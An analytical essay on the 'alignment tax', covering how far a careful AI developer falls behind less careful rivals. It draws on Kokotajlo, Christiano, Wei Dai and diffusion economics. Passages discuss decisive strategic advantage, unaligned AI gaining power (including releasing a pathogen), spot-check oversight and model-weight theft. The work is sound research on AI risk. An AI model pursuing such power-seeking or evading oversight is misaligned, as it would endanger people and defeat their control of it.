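A few months after publishing the essay, Kokotajlo realised that it contained a more serious mistake. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) explains the mistake as confusing a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in years. If everyone discovers things ten times as fast, the leader needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead. A lead in years therefore shrinks as progress accelerates, unless the leader's stock of secret ideas grows just as quickly.

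The review compares two projects to identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp, one three seconds after the other. Suppose each car speeds up by three metres per second every second. When the second car sets off, the first is 13.5 metres ahead. Five seconds later, the first is nearly 60 metres ahead, but the second still reaches every point three seconds after it. If two projects share none of their discoveries and work at a pace that depends only on how much they know, the gap in ideas widens in the same way while the gap in years stays fixed.

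Most projects don't keep all their discoveries secret. Kokotajlo supposes that the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets 90% from public research. That research greatly speeds up both the leader and the project behind it. The leader's advantage in progress grows a little, but the second project needs much less time to cover that distance.

For example, suppose the world publishes 100 useful ideas a year, and the leader has 300 secret ideas that a follower lacks. If the follower relies on published research, it is three years behind. Then research speeds up and the world publishes 1,000 ideas a year. The leader still gets 10% of its new ideas from its own secret research, which adds about 111 a year. After two years, it has 522 secret ideas, a much larger lead, but the follower is only about six months behind because it now gains 1,000 ideas a year.

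The 2019 argument still doesn't hold if we count ideas instead of years. By Kokotajlo's standard, a decisive lead would be 30 years of progress at the old pace, or 3,000 ideas, and the leader has 522. If the leader makes 10% of its new discoveries itself, it needs 24 years from the start of the faster period to accumulate 3,000. At 30%, it needs a little over six years. If the world publishes 10,000 ideas a year, those times fall to 2.4 years and about eight months, respectively.

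The leader's share of new discoveries is therefore crucial. Kokotajlo still thought that a company with 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage. But he accepted that the original argument now supported almost the opposite conclusion, because widely shared progress tends to prevent such an advantage. One reader replied that the title was still correct, since a gradual takeoff could produce a decisive advantage.

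With this correction, the time lag between two identical projects that hoard everything stays constant, so the model doesn't explain why a careful developer would fall further behind in time. Any growth in the lag has to come from the alignment cost itself, which slows the careful developer down.

Kokotajlo continued to defend the claim about leaks. In a 2025 online discussion of Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, he argued that people would still take months or years to copy a new product, even if AIs were designing products a hundred times faster. He added that spying would become harder once AIs in a data centre did the research, because fewer people would have secrets to reveal. Davidson asked why AIs couldn't speed up copying as much as invention. Kokotajlo agreed that they could speed it up almost as much if both sides had similar AIs.

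A careful developer a few months behind has capable AIs to help it copy the leader, so it won't work at the unaided human pace that Kokotajlo first had in mind. During a very fast takeoff, however, AIs that are six months old might be much slower at this work. By the time they had copied something, the leader might have replaced it.

### Whether power follows the ratio or the lag

A reader of the 2021 review asked whether the ability to take over the world would depend on a lead in ideas rather than in years. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and said the best confirmation would be historical data showing that the years needed for a decisive lead had fallen in step with the rising pace of discovery. Without such data, the answer depends on examples and on forecasts of what very capable AI could do.

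If each idea improves a model by the same percentage, a lead in ideas translates into a ratio of capabilities. Suppose every 100 ideas double capability. In the example above, the leader starts with eight times the follower's capability and has about 37 times as much two years later, while its lead in time shrinks from three years to six months. Whether the follower is in more danger at that point depends on whether the capability ratio or the lead in time determines power.

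Military history gives some support to the ratio. If a navy's ships can destroy every older ship, it matters little whether they took ten years or ten months to develop. In the 2025 discussion, Kokotajlo estimated that over the past century, a military lead of 20 years, or perhaps 40, would have let a country as small as Israel defeat one as large as the United States. With progress a hundred times as fast, a six-month lead would be equivalent to a 50-year one. Davidson estimated that six months in a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027* could amount to a millionfold difference in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The leader might have 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each much more intelligent and thinking four times as fast.

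Economic power may also depend on the ratio. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the essay under discussion, considers countries whose growth speeds up as their output rises. Suppose two such countries don't trade or copy each other, one starts with twice the other's output, and the larger economy becomes infinite after ten years under the essay's equation. The smaller country stays ten years behind throughout, but the larger has three times the smaller one's output after five years and 11 times after nine. Shortly before the tenth year, the larger country produces 99% of their combined output.

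In practice, countries do trade and copy each other. The essay concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It finds the same outcome less likely for a single company, but still plausible. A company's lead could therefore become dangerous without letting it dominate the world economy.

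The case for the lag starts with the time a leader needs to turn better AI into power. It may have to build factories, mine materials or persuade other companies to cooperate. Davidson pointed out that a leader would want help from firms such as ASML, which makes the machines for producing advanced chips. ASML could refuse and work with a competitor six months later. If factories and robots take years to build, a follower that gets equally good AI after six months may still have time to respond.

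Kokotajlo thinks better AI could shorten this stage too. A company with superintelligent AIs might hire thousands of laboratories at once, or bribe and hack anyone who refused to cooperate. He gave a probability between 5% and 50% that such AIs could develop advanced nanotechnology in under three months. Davidson agreed that the probability was above 5%, but wasn't sure that factories and other physical capital would soon double in less than three months. Computing power also matters. Kokotajlo began to describe how Israel might win with a six-month lead, then conceded that the United States, with more than ten times the chips, would catch up quickly.

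A lag is dangerous if it is longer than the time the leader needs to do something irreversible, and that time may shrink as the leader's capability grows. If construction and politics keep that time above six months, a careful developer two months behind can respond, even if its capability is a small fraction of the leader's. If the time instead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, as Kokotajlo's historical argument implies, even a constant lag will eventually be too long.

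In the running example, the careful developer is 5.5 months behind after five years. By Kokotajlo's 30-year standard, the rival's lead would be decisive if technology were advancing about 65 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. In the earlier case where growing chip supplies hold the lag at 25 days, technology would have to advance about 440 times as fast. A pessimist therefore has to show both that the capability ratio will fall and that the rival can use its lead very quickly.

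The answer may also differ between abilities. Attacking a computer network requires no new factories, so the ratio could determine the outcome within days. An attack that depends on a new kind of weapon would take longer, giving the careful developer and governments more time to react. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review distinguished a lead across many abilities from an overwhelming lead in one important ability. A careful developer could be close behind on most benchmarks and still be unable to defend against a rival's models in one important area.

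Kokotajlo now favours slowing the race. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that he and five co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, requiring AI companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. More openness would give followers access to more of the leader's discoveries, and a slower pace would make a lead of a given number of months matter less.

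## The case that a small cost can be outlasted

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose forecast Kokotajlo borrowed, accepts that an efficiency gap between safe and unsafe AI compounds. But he thinks a small gap compounds so slowly that the world will have changed beyond recognition before the gap matters. He gave a figure for this in about 2015, in the comments under *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, a post Wei Dai had published two years earlier.

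Dai worried that the same AI design could be safe or unsafe depending on who oversees it, since an overseer who cares less about safety will approve risky improvements sooner. Christiano guessed that caution would reduce productivity by about 1%, and probably less. With a gap that small, he wrote, "we can basically wait it out". If a tenth of the world starts out malicious, and so uses the unsafe version, its share will rise to only 11% by the time the economy has grown a thousandfold.

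### The arithmetic of shares

Christiano didn't show his working, but the figure is easy to reproduce with odds. A 10% share is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Suppose the growth rate of the malicious group's resources is always 1% higher than everyone else's (3.03% a year against 3%, for example). When everyone else's resources multiply by G, the malicious group's multiply by G^1.01, so

new odds = old odds × G^0.01

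If G is 1,000, the odds rise by a factor of 1.07 to 0.119, which is a share of 10.6%. For a larger gap, the exponent changes:

| Growth advantage of unsafe AI | Unsafe share after the rest has grown 1,000-fold | Growth of the rest before the unsafe share reaches half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.6% | About 10^95-fold |
| 10% | 18% | 3.5 billion-fold |
| 30% | 47% | 1,500-fold |
| 50% | 78% | 81-fold |
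| 100% | 99% | 9-fold |

The running example follows the same formula. Over the careful developer's first ten generations, the odds double in the rival's favour, as in the table's second row. Christiano and the pessimists can therefore agree about compounding and still expect different outcomes, partly because they start from different shares. When the odds double, a careful developer that starts with half falls to a third, while Christiano's careful majority falls from 90% to 82%. If the careful developers were the 10% minority, the same gap would cut their share to about 5%, though a 1% gap would leave them with 9.4%.

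### Growth matters and years don't

A fast takeoff doesn't by itself refute the argument, because the formula has no term for time. With a 1% gap, each doubling of the economy raises the malicious group's odds by 0.7%, whether the doubling takes twenty years or a month. Christiano compared a thousandfold expansion of the economy to the whole period from AD 0 to 2015, and found it implausible that the AI situation would stay the same throughout. If AI produced all that growth in a decade, the malicious share would still end at 10.6%.

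How long a careful majority has to wait depends on whether power follows economic output or the capability of the best models. An economy growing 3% a year takes about 230 years to grow a thousandfold, while capability in the running example takes five years. The wait may therefore be very long if power follows economic output, but could be much shorter if it follows capability.

### Whether 1% of productivity is 1% of growth

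Christiano saw a weakness in his own calculation. A project that is 1% more productive can earn much more than 1% extra profit to reinvest. Suppose a careful company spends 90 to earn 100, while a less careful one spends 90 to earn 101. The less careful company has 11 to reinvest and the careful one has 10, a 10% advantage. If both spend 97 instead, they have 4 and 3 to reinvest, a 33% advantage. If growth follows reinvested profit, the malicious share after a thousandfold expansion is 18% in the first case and 53% in the second.

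Dai had been about to raise the same point and thought AI would make the problem worse. Because developers can copy AIs, few customers would have reason to hire one that is 99% efficient when they could hire a copy of the best.

Christiano replied that a project gains this extra advantage only if it sells a lot to the rest of the world, and such a project is much easier to regulate than one that works in secret. A secretive project would escape regulation but keep an advantage of only about 1%. Without the profit problem, he would have found waiting almost completely satisfactory for gaps of 1% or even 5%. He also conceded that the issue was probably too complicated for such vague theorising to be accurate.

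### Whether the cost stays at 1%

Dai's main objection was that 1% is far too low. When an AI invents an improvement to itself, a cautious overseer may want an explanation that a person can follow. Producing that explanation and waiting for the overseer to think it through could take more than 1% of the resources that went into the invention, or even more than 100%.

Christiano's answer was to check very rarely. If the overseer demands a full justification for one improvement in 10,000, each justification can take a hundred times the resources of the improvement itself and still add only 1% to the average resources used per improvement. Other AIs could do most of the evaluation. If the world was moving fast, he expected the delay to be a bigger problem than the extra resources, though he thought there were ways to shorten it.

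Dai was not persuaded, because even when nobody checks, the AI has to predict what the overseer would think, which means modelling the overseer and all the AIs that would help with the evaluation. Christiano thought the AI could usually take a good action and work out how to defend it if somebody asked. This depends on whether an overseer can be shown that the best plans are good. If not, the AI has to settle for worse plans, and random checks don't recover that loss.

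Human oversight also becomes relatively more expensive as AI gets cheaper. Christiano recognised this problem in an essay from the same period, *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*. If a person's review costs $1 for every $99 of AI work, it adds about 1%. If the AI work gets ten times cheaper and the review doesn't, it adds 10%, and after another tenfold fall it adds 101%. He concludes that, in the long run, a system can be efficient only if it needs a negligible amount of human labour. A careful developer that insists on more would move down the table as its AIs improve, much as a fixed waiting period takes up a larger share of each generation when generations get shorter.

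Anthropic's recent delays also suggest that 1% is optimistic. If every six-month generation included a six-week delay that stopped all work, the gap would be about 23%, enough to raise the unsafe share from 10% to 35% over a thousandfold expansion. A 14-day stop in each generation would raise the share to 16%. The actual gap is smaller because work continues during the delays, and the six-week delay may never recur, but a developer would have to recover most of the lost time to get the gap down to 1%.

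### How much coordination a gap demands

Christiano expected the careful majority to respond to a decline in its share. *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* divides responses to AI risk into technical ones, which make safe AI more efficient, and social ones, which stop people from using unsafe AI even though it works better. Success at one makes up for weakness at the other. Christiano thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10% efficiency gap but is pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold one.

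The tax needed to cancel a growth advantage shows why the difference is so large. A government would have to take about 1% of the returns on unsafe AI to cancel a 1% advantage, 9% to cancel a 10% advantage, and 90% to cancel a tenfold one. Few people would go to much trouble to avoid a 1% tax, but a 90% tax would give them a strong reason to hide or leave the country.

The essay estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply a project's relative influence by 30 to 1,000 every decade, depending on whether the comparison is with average economic growth or with the return on other investments. If one thousandth of the world's resources went into unsafe AI, those projects would control about 3% of the total after ten years at the lower estimate and half at the higher, so even a small failure of the controls would be dangerous. If the productivity advantage were 10%, a government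 could miss many unsafe projects and correct the mistake years later.

In the thread under Dai's post, Christiano listed some mild measures that might close a 1% gap. Governments could require every project to keep a minimum number of people involved, or spend the proceeds of a small tax on safe projects. Honest people might prefer not to trade with projects they distrust. Designers or the police could keep some oversight of systems they don't own. He described all this as unusually wild speculation and doubted that any particular measure would be important.

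These measures work only if someone can tell which projects are unsafe. Christiano argued that safe and unsafe projects must differ visibly, since a project that imitated a safe one perfectly would also bear its costs. Dai replied that outsiders might see only that a project was advancing surprisingly fast, which could have many explanations, while insiders would find ways to justify what they were doing. Safety is also a matter of degree, so it's unclear where a law should draw the line. Christiano thought oversight could easily make evaders lose more than the 1% they gained, though he didn't claim it would catch everyone.

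Dai's reply is stronger when the cost consists of judgement. An inspector can count the people in a building or check whether a company waited fourteen days, but would find it much harder to establish that the company's researchers should have worried more about an odd test result.

### Spending a lead

A careful project can also survive a large efficiency gap between safe and unsafe AI if it starts far enough ahead. *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* describes a social solution in which a single, especially safety-conscious project develops most AI. Its lead lets it use safe but inefficient AI if it can keep that lead indefinitely or until somebody works out how to make safe AI efficient.

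In the running example, a careful developer that starts six months ahead and takes 10% longer over each generation stays ahead for 66 months. If alignment work doubles the length of its generations, the rival catches up after 12 months, and if it makes them ten times as long, the rival catches up in less than seven.

In a postscript, Christiano considers a more extreme version, "foom", in which AI goes from unremarkable to radically superhuman within days or weeks. If an efficient project would need one week to take over the world, a project a tenth as efficient would need ten weeks, and the delay would be a problem only if a competitor were close behind. Christiano thinks such a jump is unlikely, but he says people who expect it should be more willing than he is to accept very inefficient safe AI.

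### The strategy-stealing assumption

If safe and unsafe AI were equally efficient, the exponent in the formula would be zero and shares would never change. This also requires that an unaligned AI have no way to gain power that careful people couldn't copy. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that wins a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning resources and power they can later use for whatever they decide they want. For example, if an unaligned AI would gain by investing in chip factories, people can have their own AIs do the same. Under this assumption, people who begin with 99% of the world's resources should end with about 99% of the influence.

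The name comes from game theory. In some symmetric games, where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. The real world is much less symmetric. An unaligned AI could release a pathogen that kills people and leaves computers running, and people couldn't copy that strategy without killing themselves. The AI might also act as a single unit while its opponents argued among themselves.

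Christiano offered the assumption as something to use in an argument. Dai replied that people were treating it as a goal, and that making it true might be too hard. He also thought obedience conflicted with competitiveness, because people make mistakes and can't follow subtle plans, so an AI that respects its user's wishes may lose to one that simply pursues power. Christiano answered that the user would ask for flexible influence and leave the plans to the AI, which could judge as well as any unaligned AI which resources were worth having.

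They also disagreed about patience. Unaligned AIs may care more about the distant future than people do, and so put more of their resources towards it. Christiano thought this would give them a one-time advantage but leave the basic dynamics unchanged, much like a level cost. Dai pointed out that a one-time loss could still include much of the future's potential value. Christiano also worried that some people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

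### When shares don't shift gradually

Kokotajlo's argument about decisive leads suggests that a share of 82% is worth little if the other side can take everything once it reaches some threshold. In a discussion with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano (2015) imagined a race between two projects in which the more productive one takes over the world. If luck typically makes a project's productivity vary by a factor of two, a project with a 5% handicap still has about a 48% chance of winning. He called such a handicap regrettable but far from catastrophic.

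The toy model has only one round, and Christiano noted that the disadvantage grows with time if the luck averages out. If each project's luck is drawn afresh in every generation and the 5% handicap applies every time, the careful project's chance of being ahead falls to about 43% after ten generations and 30% after a hundred. If luck matters less, so that productivity typically varies by only 10%, the chance is 35% after just one generation. The handicap also matters more when more than two projects are racing.

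In the same discussion, Christiano said that his bigger concern in practice was mismeasurement, because researchers can easily persuade themselves that a safe approach is 10% as effective as the alternative when it is really 0.0001% as effective. His tolerance for a small gap therefore doesn't support a developer that merely hopes its gap is small. Because of the risk of mismeasurement, he thought researchers should aim for methods whose relative cost shrinks towards zero as AI improves, unless that proves impossible.

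### How the dangerous period could end

Waiting helps only if something eventually stops the unsafe share from growing. According to the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry, Christiano distinguishes between reducing the tax, by making AI designs easier to align, and getting developers to bear it, by persuading them or helping them coordinate. Either could stop the unsafe share from growing. If research halved a 10% gap with every tenfold expansion of the economy, the unsafe share would never pass 15%.

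Christiano also sets a fairly modest goal for the present generation. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports that he wants to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when building them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, counts success only if nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. By Christiano's standard, people have to keep the gap tolerable until they can hand the problem to capable, aligned successors. He put the chance of solving AI safety on paper in advance at one in three or better, and he expects AI that resembles current systems to be easier to align than the institute does.

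Calendar time matters again if ending the gap depends on people. Suppose governments need five years to agree on a rule that removes a 30% gap. In an economy growing 3% a year, the unsafe share rises from 10% to 10.4% while they negotiate. If the economy doubles every year, the unsafe share rises to 24%.

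## The case that shared knowledge and cheap catch-up limit the gap

In Christiano's calculation, the less careful side has a permanent growth advantage. But a developer that falls behind can learn from the leader, and the further behind it is, the more it can learn. If this effect is strong enough, a careful developer can incur an alignment cost in every generation and still eventually stop falling further behind. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1960s, mostly in countries and manufacturing firms.

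### What economists assume about catching up

*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) begins with American farmers. Better educated farmers adopted new methods earlier because they could judge from journals and government advice which ones would be profitable. Less educated farmers sensibly waited until a method had worked for somebody they knew.

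The paper offers two models of this delay. In both, the stock of known techniques grows at a constant rate and everyday practice lags behind it. In the first, the lag is a set length of time, which is shorter when people are better educated. In the second, practice improves in proportion to the gap between what is known and what people use. Nelson and Phelps found the second more realistic, since a larger backlog of unused techniques offers more profit to anyone who adopts them. In that model, the gap settles at a constant proportion, which is wider when knowledge grows faster and narrower when people are better educated.

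In the second model, followers make no discoveries while catching up. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) adds such discoveries, so a country grows partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leading country's technology. A country with weaker research falls behind at first. As the gap widens, it has more to absorb, until it grows as fast as the leader but at a lower level.

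In *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*, Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1995) argue that followers gain on leaders because copying is cheaper than inventing over some range. Copying becomes more expensive as a follower gets closer, so the follower's growth slows. In the long run, the leaders' discoveries set the growth rate for everyone.

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) contains the closest model to a race between AI companies. It has two firms in each industry and assumes that a firm that is behind must draw level before it can compete for the lead, so it can't overtake its rival with a single discovery. This matches the position of a careful developer that copies well but has no advantage in making new discoveries.

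### Where the ratio settles

The Benhabib and Spiegel model needs only three numbers to describe the careful developer. The rival's capability L grows at a rate g. The careful developer's capability F grows more slowly through its own work, by a share q, but it also learns from the rival at a rate f, the diffusion rate:

dL/dt = gL

dF/dt = (1−q)gF + f(L − F)

If R is the capability ratio F/L, these two equations give

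dR/dt = f − (f + qg)R

The ratio stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, so it settles at

R = f/(f + qg)

In the running example, g is 1.39 a year and q is 0.091, so their product is 0.126. If f is 0.5, the ratio settles at 0.5/0.626, or about 0.80. After five years it is 0.81, compared with 0.53 if the careful developer learns nothing from its rival.

At a diffusion rate of 0.5, learning alone would close about 39% of a gap in a year if the rival stood still. The share is less than half because there is less left to learn as the gap shrinks. The 0.5 rate is only an illustration, and the table shows how much the results depend on it.

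| Diffusion rate (f) | Pace of progress | Capability ratio settles at | Time lag settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Running example | Falls towards zero | Grows without limit |
| 0.1 | Running example | 0.44 | 7.1 months |
| 0.5 | Running example | 0.80 | 1.9 months |
| 2 | Running example | 0.94 | 16 days |
| 0.5 | Ten times faster | 0.28 | 33 days |
| 5 | Ten times faster | 0.80 | 6 days |

Any diffusion keeps the ratio from falling to zero, but if diffusion is weak, the ratio may still settle too low to be of much use. When f is 0.01, the careful developer ends up with 7% of the rival's capability.

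Gan comes closest to estimating f for AI. In Gan's scenario, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month through diffusion, an annual rate of about 1.3. The formula would then give a ratio of 0.91, though this is only approximate because Gan measures capability on an index from 0 to 1 instead of counting doublings. The 10.6% is also an assumption rather than an observation. It is the rate at which a follower six months behind would need about a year to catch a leader that had stopped, and both of those figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project.

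### If progress speeds up and learning does not

Most of the disagreement about takeoff concerns the last two rows of the table. If AI makes research ten times faster but the careful developer learns from its rival no faster than before, the ratio drops from 0.80 to 0.28. If that learning also becomes ten times faster, the ratio stays at 0.80.

The lag shrinks in both cases. At the faster pace with the old diffusion rate, the careful developer is 33 days behind instead of nearly two months. But the rival now doubles its capability every 18 days, so a 33-day lag is almost two doublings, while the earlier two-month lag was about a third of one. Whether the careful developer is worse off depends on how quickly its rival can turn a capability advantage into power.

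The first Nelson and Phelps model gives a worse result for the careful developer. If knowledge takes a fixed 1.9 months to reach that developer however fast research moves, the ratio falls to about 0.11 at the faster pace. The delay could stay fixed if most of it came from something like a product release schedule, which doesn't get shorter when there is more to learn.

If progress keeps accelerating, the ratio never settles. It keeps chasing a level that falls as g rises, unless f rises just as quickly.

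### Whether a distant leader is harder to learn from

So far, a wider gap has always helped the follower learn, but it may also make learning harder. A developer with a few thousand chips gains little from a method that works only on a hundred thousand, and researchers who missed the last three advances may not understand the fourth.

Benhabib and Spiegel allow for this with a second version of their model, in which diffusion weakens as the leader gets further ahead. A follower then catches up slowly when it is very close to the leader or very far behind, and fastest in between. The ratio settles at 1 − qg/f if f is larger than qg, and otherwise falls to zero.

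At today's pace in the running example, this hardly matters, since the ratio settles at 0.75 instead of 0.80. But once progress is more than about four times as fast, with f still at 0.5, the careful developer keeps falling further behind its rival indefinitely, whereas in the original version the ratio would settle at 0.50.

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on the productivity of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, using years of schooling to measure how well each country could absorb technology. The data favoured the version in which a follower can keep falling further behind. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep pace with the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. By 1995 only four countries were still below the threshold, which had risen slightly.

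This is weak evidence about AI companies. The statistical case for the second version is not overwhelming even for countries, and a leading AI lab that is a few months behind is very different from a country where most adults never went to school. The result is more worrying for a careful developer that has already lost its revenue, chips and best staff, because it would need those to absorb its rival's discoveries.

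### How much cheaper copying has to be

Suppose a careful developer is trying to keep up with a rival, that repeating a known advance takes a fraction k of the time needed to discover it, and that caution makes the careful developer take 1 + s times as long over everything. The careful developer then takes k(1 + s) times as long to repeat each advance as its rival took to discover it, so the gap narrows while k(1 + s) is below 1.

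The economist Edwin Mansfield measured something close to k. His *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. On average, imitators took 70% as long as the innovator and spent 65% as much. The figures came from actual imitations for 34 of the products and from the innovators' detailed estimates for the other 14, which nobody had yet copied.

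If repeating a generation takes 70% of the time the rival spent on it (k = 0.7), and the careful developer works 10% more slowly (s = 0.1), the careful developer needs 77% of the rival's time. It repeats a six-month generation in about 4.6 months and gains about 1.4 months on its rival each time. It would still gain with any slowdown below about 43%.

But a careful developer that copies its rival can't gain on it forever, because it can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. If it starts copying each model on the day the rival finishes it, it finishes 4.6 months later and then has nothing to copy for six weeks. It could spend those weeks on its own discoveries, but it makes those more slowly than the rival does, so it doesn't overtake. Copying therefore limits the lag to 4.6 months. A careful developer that works alone falls 0.6 months further behind with each generation and passes that limit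 in the eighth. If the copier can copy useful parts of a model before the rival finishes the whole, the limit is lower.

Individual products varied widely around the average of 0.7. For about half of Mansfield's products, the imitator needed either less than 40% of the innovator's time or more than 100%. At 40%, a careful developer could take two and a half times as long as it otherwise would and still keep up. At 100%, any time added by alignment work would put it behind. Imitation cost at least as much as the original for about one product in seven, often because the innovator had know-how from related products that wasn't disclosed in patents and that rivals couldn't easily get.

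The condition k(1+s) < 1 is also slightly too generous, because it assumes that copying shortens the alignment work along with everything else. A rival that does no alignment work leaves none to copy. If the careful developer has to do all of its own, the condition becomes k + s < 1, and with k at 0.7 the upper limit on s falls from 43% to 30%.

That difference determines what happens when the careful developer stops completely for 60 days in each 180-day generation. Copying takes 126 days and the stop takes 60, for a total of 186, so the developer falls six days further behind each generation. Without copying, it would fall 60 days further behind. If generations shorten to 30 days, copying takes 21 days but the stop still takes 60, so the developer loses 51 days per generation. Copying can offset a delay proportional to generation length almost indefinitely, but it can't offset much of a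 fixed delay when generations are short.

### How knowledge gets from one developer to another

The diffusion rate combines several channels, and a careful developer may refuse to use some of them. The channels also differ in how much they would speed up if AI did more of the research.

A careful developer can ethically read a rival's published papers, and AI can help it find useful ones and try out their methods. But AI does not make the rival more willing to publish. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes AI research as unusually open, citing Meta's LLaMA model, which leaked in March 2023 and led to a whole family of derived models. A leak on that scale makes knowledge public whether or not a particular company would have used the stolen file.

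Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that trade secret law doesn't cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience, so a careful developer can hire a rival's researchers as long as they bring no confidential documents. It might recruit more easily than its rivals if researchers prefer to work somewhere careful. But people need weeks or months to change jobs, however fast their AIs work. If AIs do most of the research, a new recruit may also know less about how their last employer's model was developed.

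A released product shows other developers that a capability is possible, even if they never see how the product works. This saves them from spending months on an approach that might have failed. They can also lawfully test the product and try to build something similar. AI should make the testing and building faster, but the rival that developed the product decides when to release it.

A developer can get more out of a rival's model through distillation, which means training its own model on the rival model's answers. Better AI probably speeds this up, because models produce more and better answers in less time. A careful developer may still have to abstain, because the rival's terms of service may forbid distillation and a model trained on a badly aligned model's outputs might pick up some of its habits. Checking for those habits would add to the developer's alignment costs.

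Theft is the fastest channel, since a thief who takes a model's weights doesn't have to repeat any of the training. Theft may get faster as AI gets better at breaking into computers, though AI can also help defend them. A developer that obeys the law can't use this channel.

Shared suppliers help both the careful developer and its rivals, even if neither copies the other. When a chip maker sells a faster chip, the careful developer can buy it too, if it has the money. This benefit grows only as fast as factories can adopt better designs.

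The careful developer's diffusion rate is therefore probably lower than a less careful developer's would be in the same position. If giving up theft and distillation reduced f from 0.5 to 0.3, the ratio would settle at 0.70 instead of 0.80, which is tolerable. The same restriction can lower the ratio more in a faster race. Suppose progress speeds up tenfold and half of the diffusion speeds up with it. The ratio would settle at 0.69 for a developer that used every channel, but at 0.17 for a careful developer that refused to use the half that sped up.

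### What knowledge can't supply

A developer can learn a rival's methods without getting its chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated the effects of methods and chips for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with its training compute, release date and developer.

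Training compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Over the period, better methods shared across the field reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 7.5, while the compute used to train the top models grew about 5,000-fold.

Further from the frontier, methods mattered much more. Among the large developers, the compute needed to reach a fairly low score fell by a factor of 50, with shared and private methods contributing about equally. Some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others, which suggests that some have secret methods that others could learn. Efficiency varied widely even among models from the same company.

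These results are encouraging for a careful developer with as many chips as its rival, because it can buy most of what it needs to stay near the frontier, and the rival's secrets account for less of the lead than they may seem to. The results are discouraging for a developer whose caution has reduced its revenue and therefore its supply of chips, since reading published research won't make up for the missing chips at the frontier. That developer could still reach any fixed level of capability cheaply a little later, which may be enough to defend against the dangers posed by last year's models.

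The data stop in early 2025, before AI did much of the research. If AI now finds better methods faster, secrets may account for more of the lead than they did then.

### When the leader keeps its models to itself

A leader that fears copying can restrict most of these channels. It can stop publishing, keep its best model for its own researchers and sell only a weaker one, which leaves followers nothing new to distil or imitate. In Kokotajlo's hoarding model, such a leader keeps learning from everyone else. Mansfield found that secrecy sometimes protects an invention better than a patent does. Patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of only 11%, and competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying easier by forcing the innovator to disclose how the product worked.

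If secrecy cut the diffusion rate from 0.5 to 0.1, the ratio would eventually fall from 0.80 to 0.44, though at the running example's pace it would still be 0.67 after two years and 0.56 after five. Hiding models also raises the maximum lag. If the rival uses each model privately for three months before outsiders learn anything from it, a developer that needs 4.6 months to copy it will be 7.6 months behind.

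*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) considers this objection to its forecast that models with modest budgets will catch up with the frontier. It accepts that secret algorithms and data could slow catch-up substantially, but argues that catch-up continues in the long run as long as the field's shared progress doesn't stop completely. The formula above has the same property, since any positive f gives a positive ratio. But eventual catch-up does little to help a careful developer if the rival does something irreversible first.

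Total secrecy would be expensive for the leader, because a company that sells nothing has to pay for its chips some other way. But if it sells access to a strong model, others can learn from that model. A leader with patient investors, like DeepMind in 2019, can put off this choice for longer. The case for cheap catch-up is therefore weaker the less the leader depends on customers.

### Whether copying speeds up the race

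Easy copying may also lead a leading rival to spend less on making discoveries, since they would soon reach everyone. Barro and Sala-i-Martin conclude that when property rights in ideas are weak, leaders have too little incentive to invent and followers have too much incentive to copy.

In the step-by-step model, firms work hardest when they are level, because a small advance then lets them pull ahead of a close competitor. A little imitation almost always speeds up growth by keeping firms level more often, but a lot of imitation slows it down. Growth falls towards zero as copying becomes effortless, because firms have little reason to pursue a lead they would lose immediately.

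*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a model in which open source slows racing labs to the pace they would choose together. Much of their rush comes from competing for a prize, and removing that competition eliminates more than nine tenths of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and coordinating. This looks like the extreme case of the step-by-step model, where nobody can keep a lead for long. AI companies that sell access to their models but keep the weights secret may fall between the extremes, where a careful developer that stays close to its rival could make that rival go faster.

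### When the careful developer is in front

Diffusion helps whoever is behind, so it works against a careful developer that leads. If the rival learns from the careful developer at a rate of 0.5, a six-month lead in the running example lasts 29 months instead of 66. After the rival overtakes, diffusion limits how far the careful developer falls behind, and its capability approaches 80% of the rival's.

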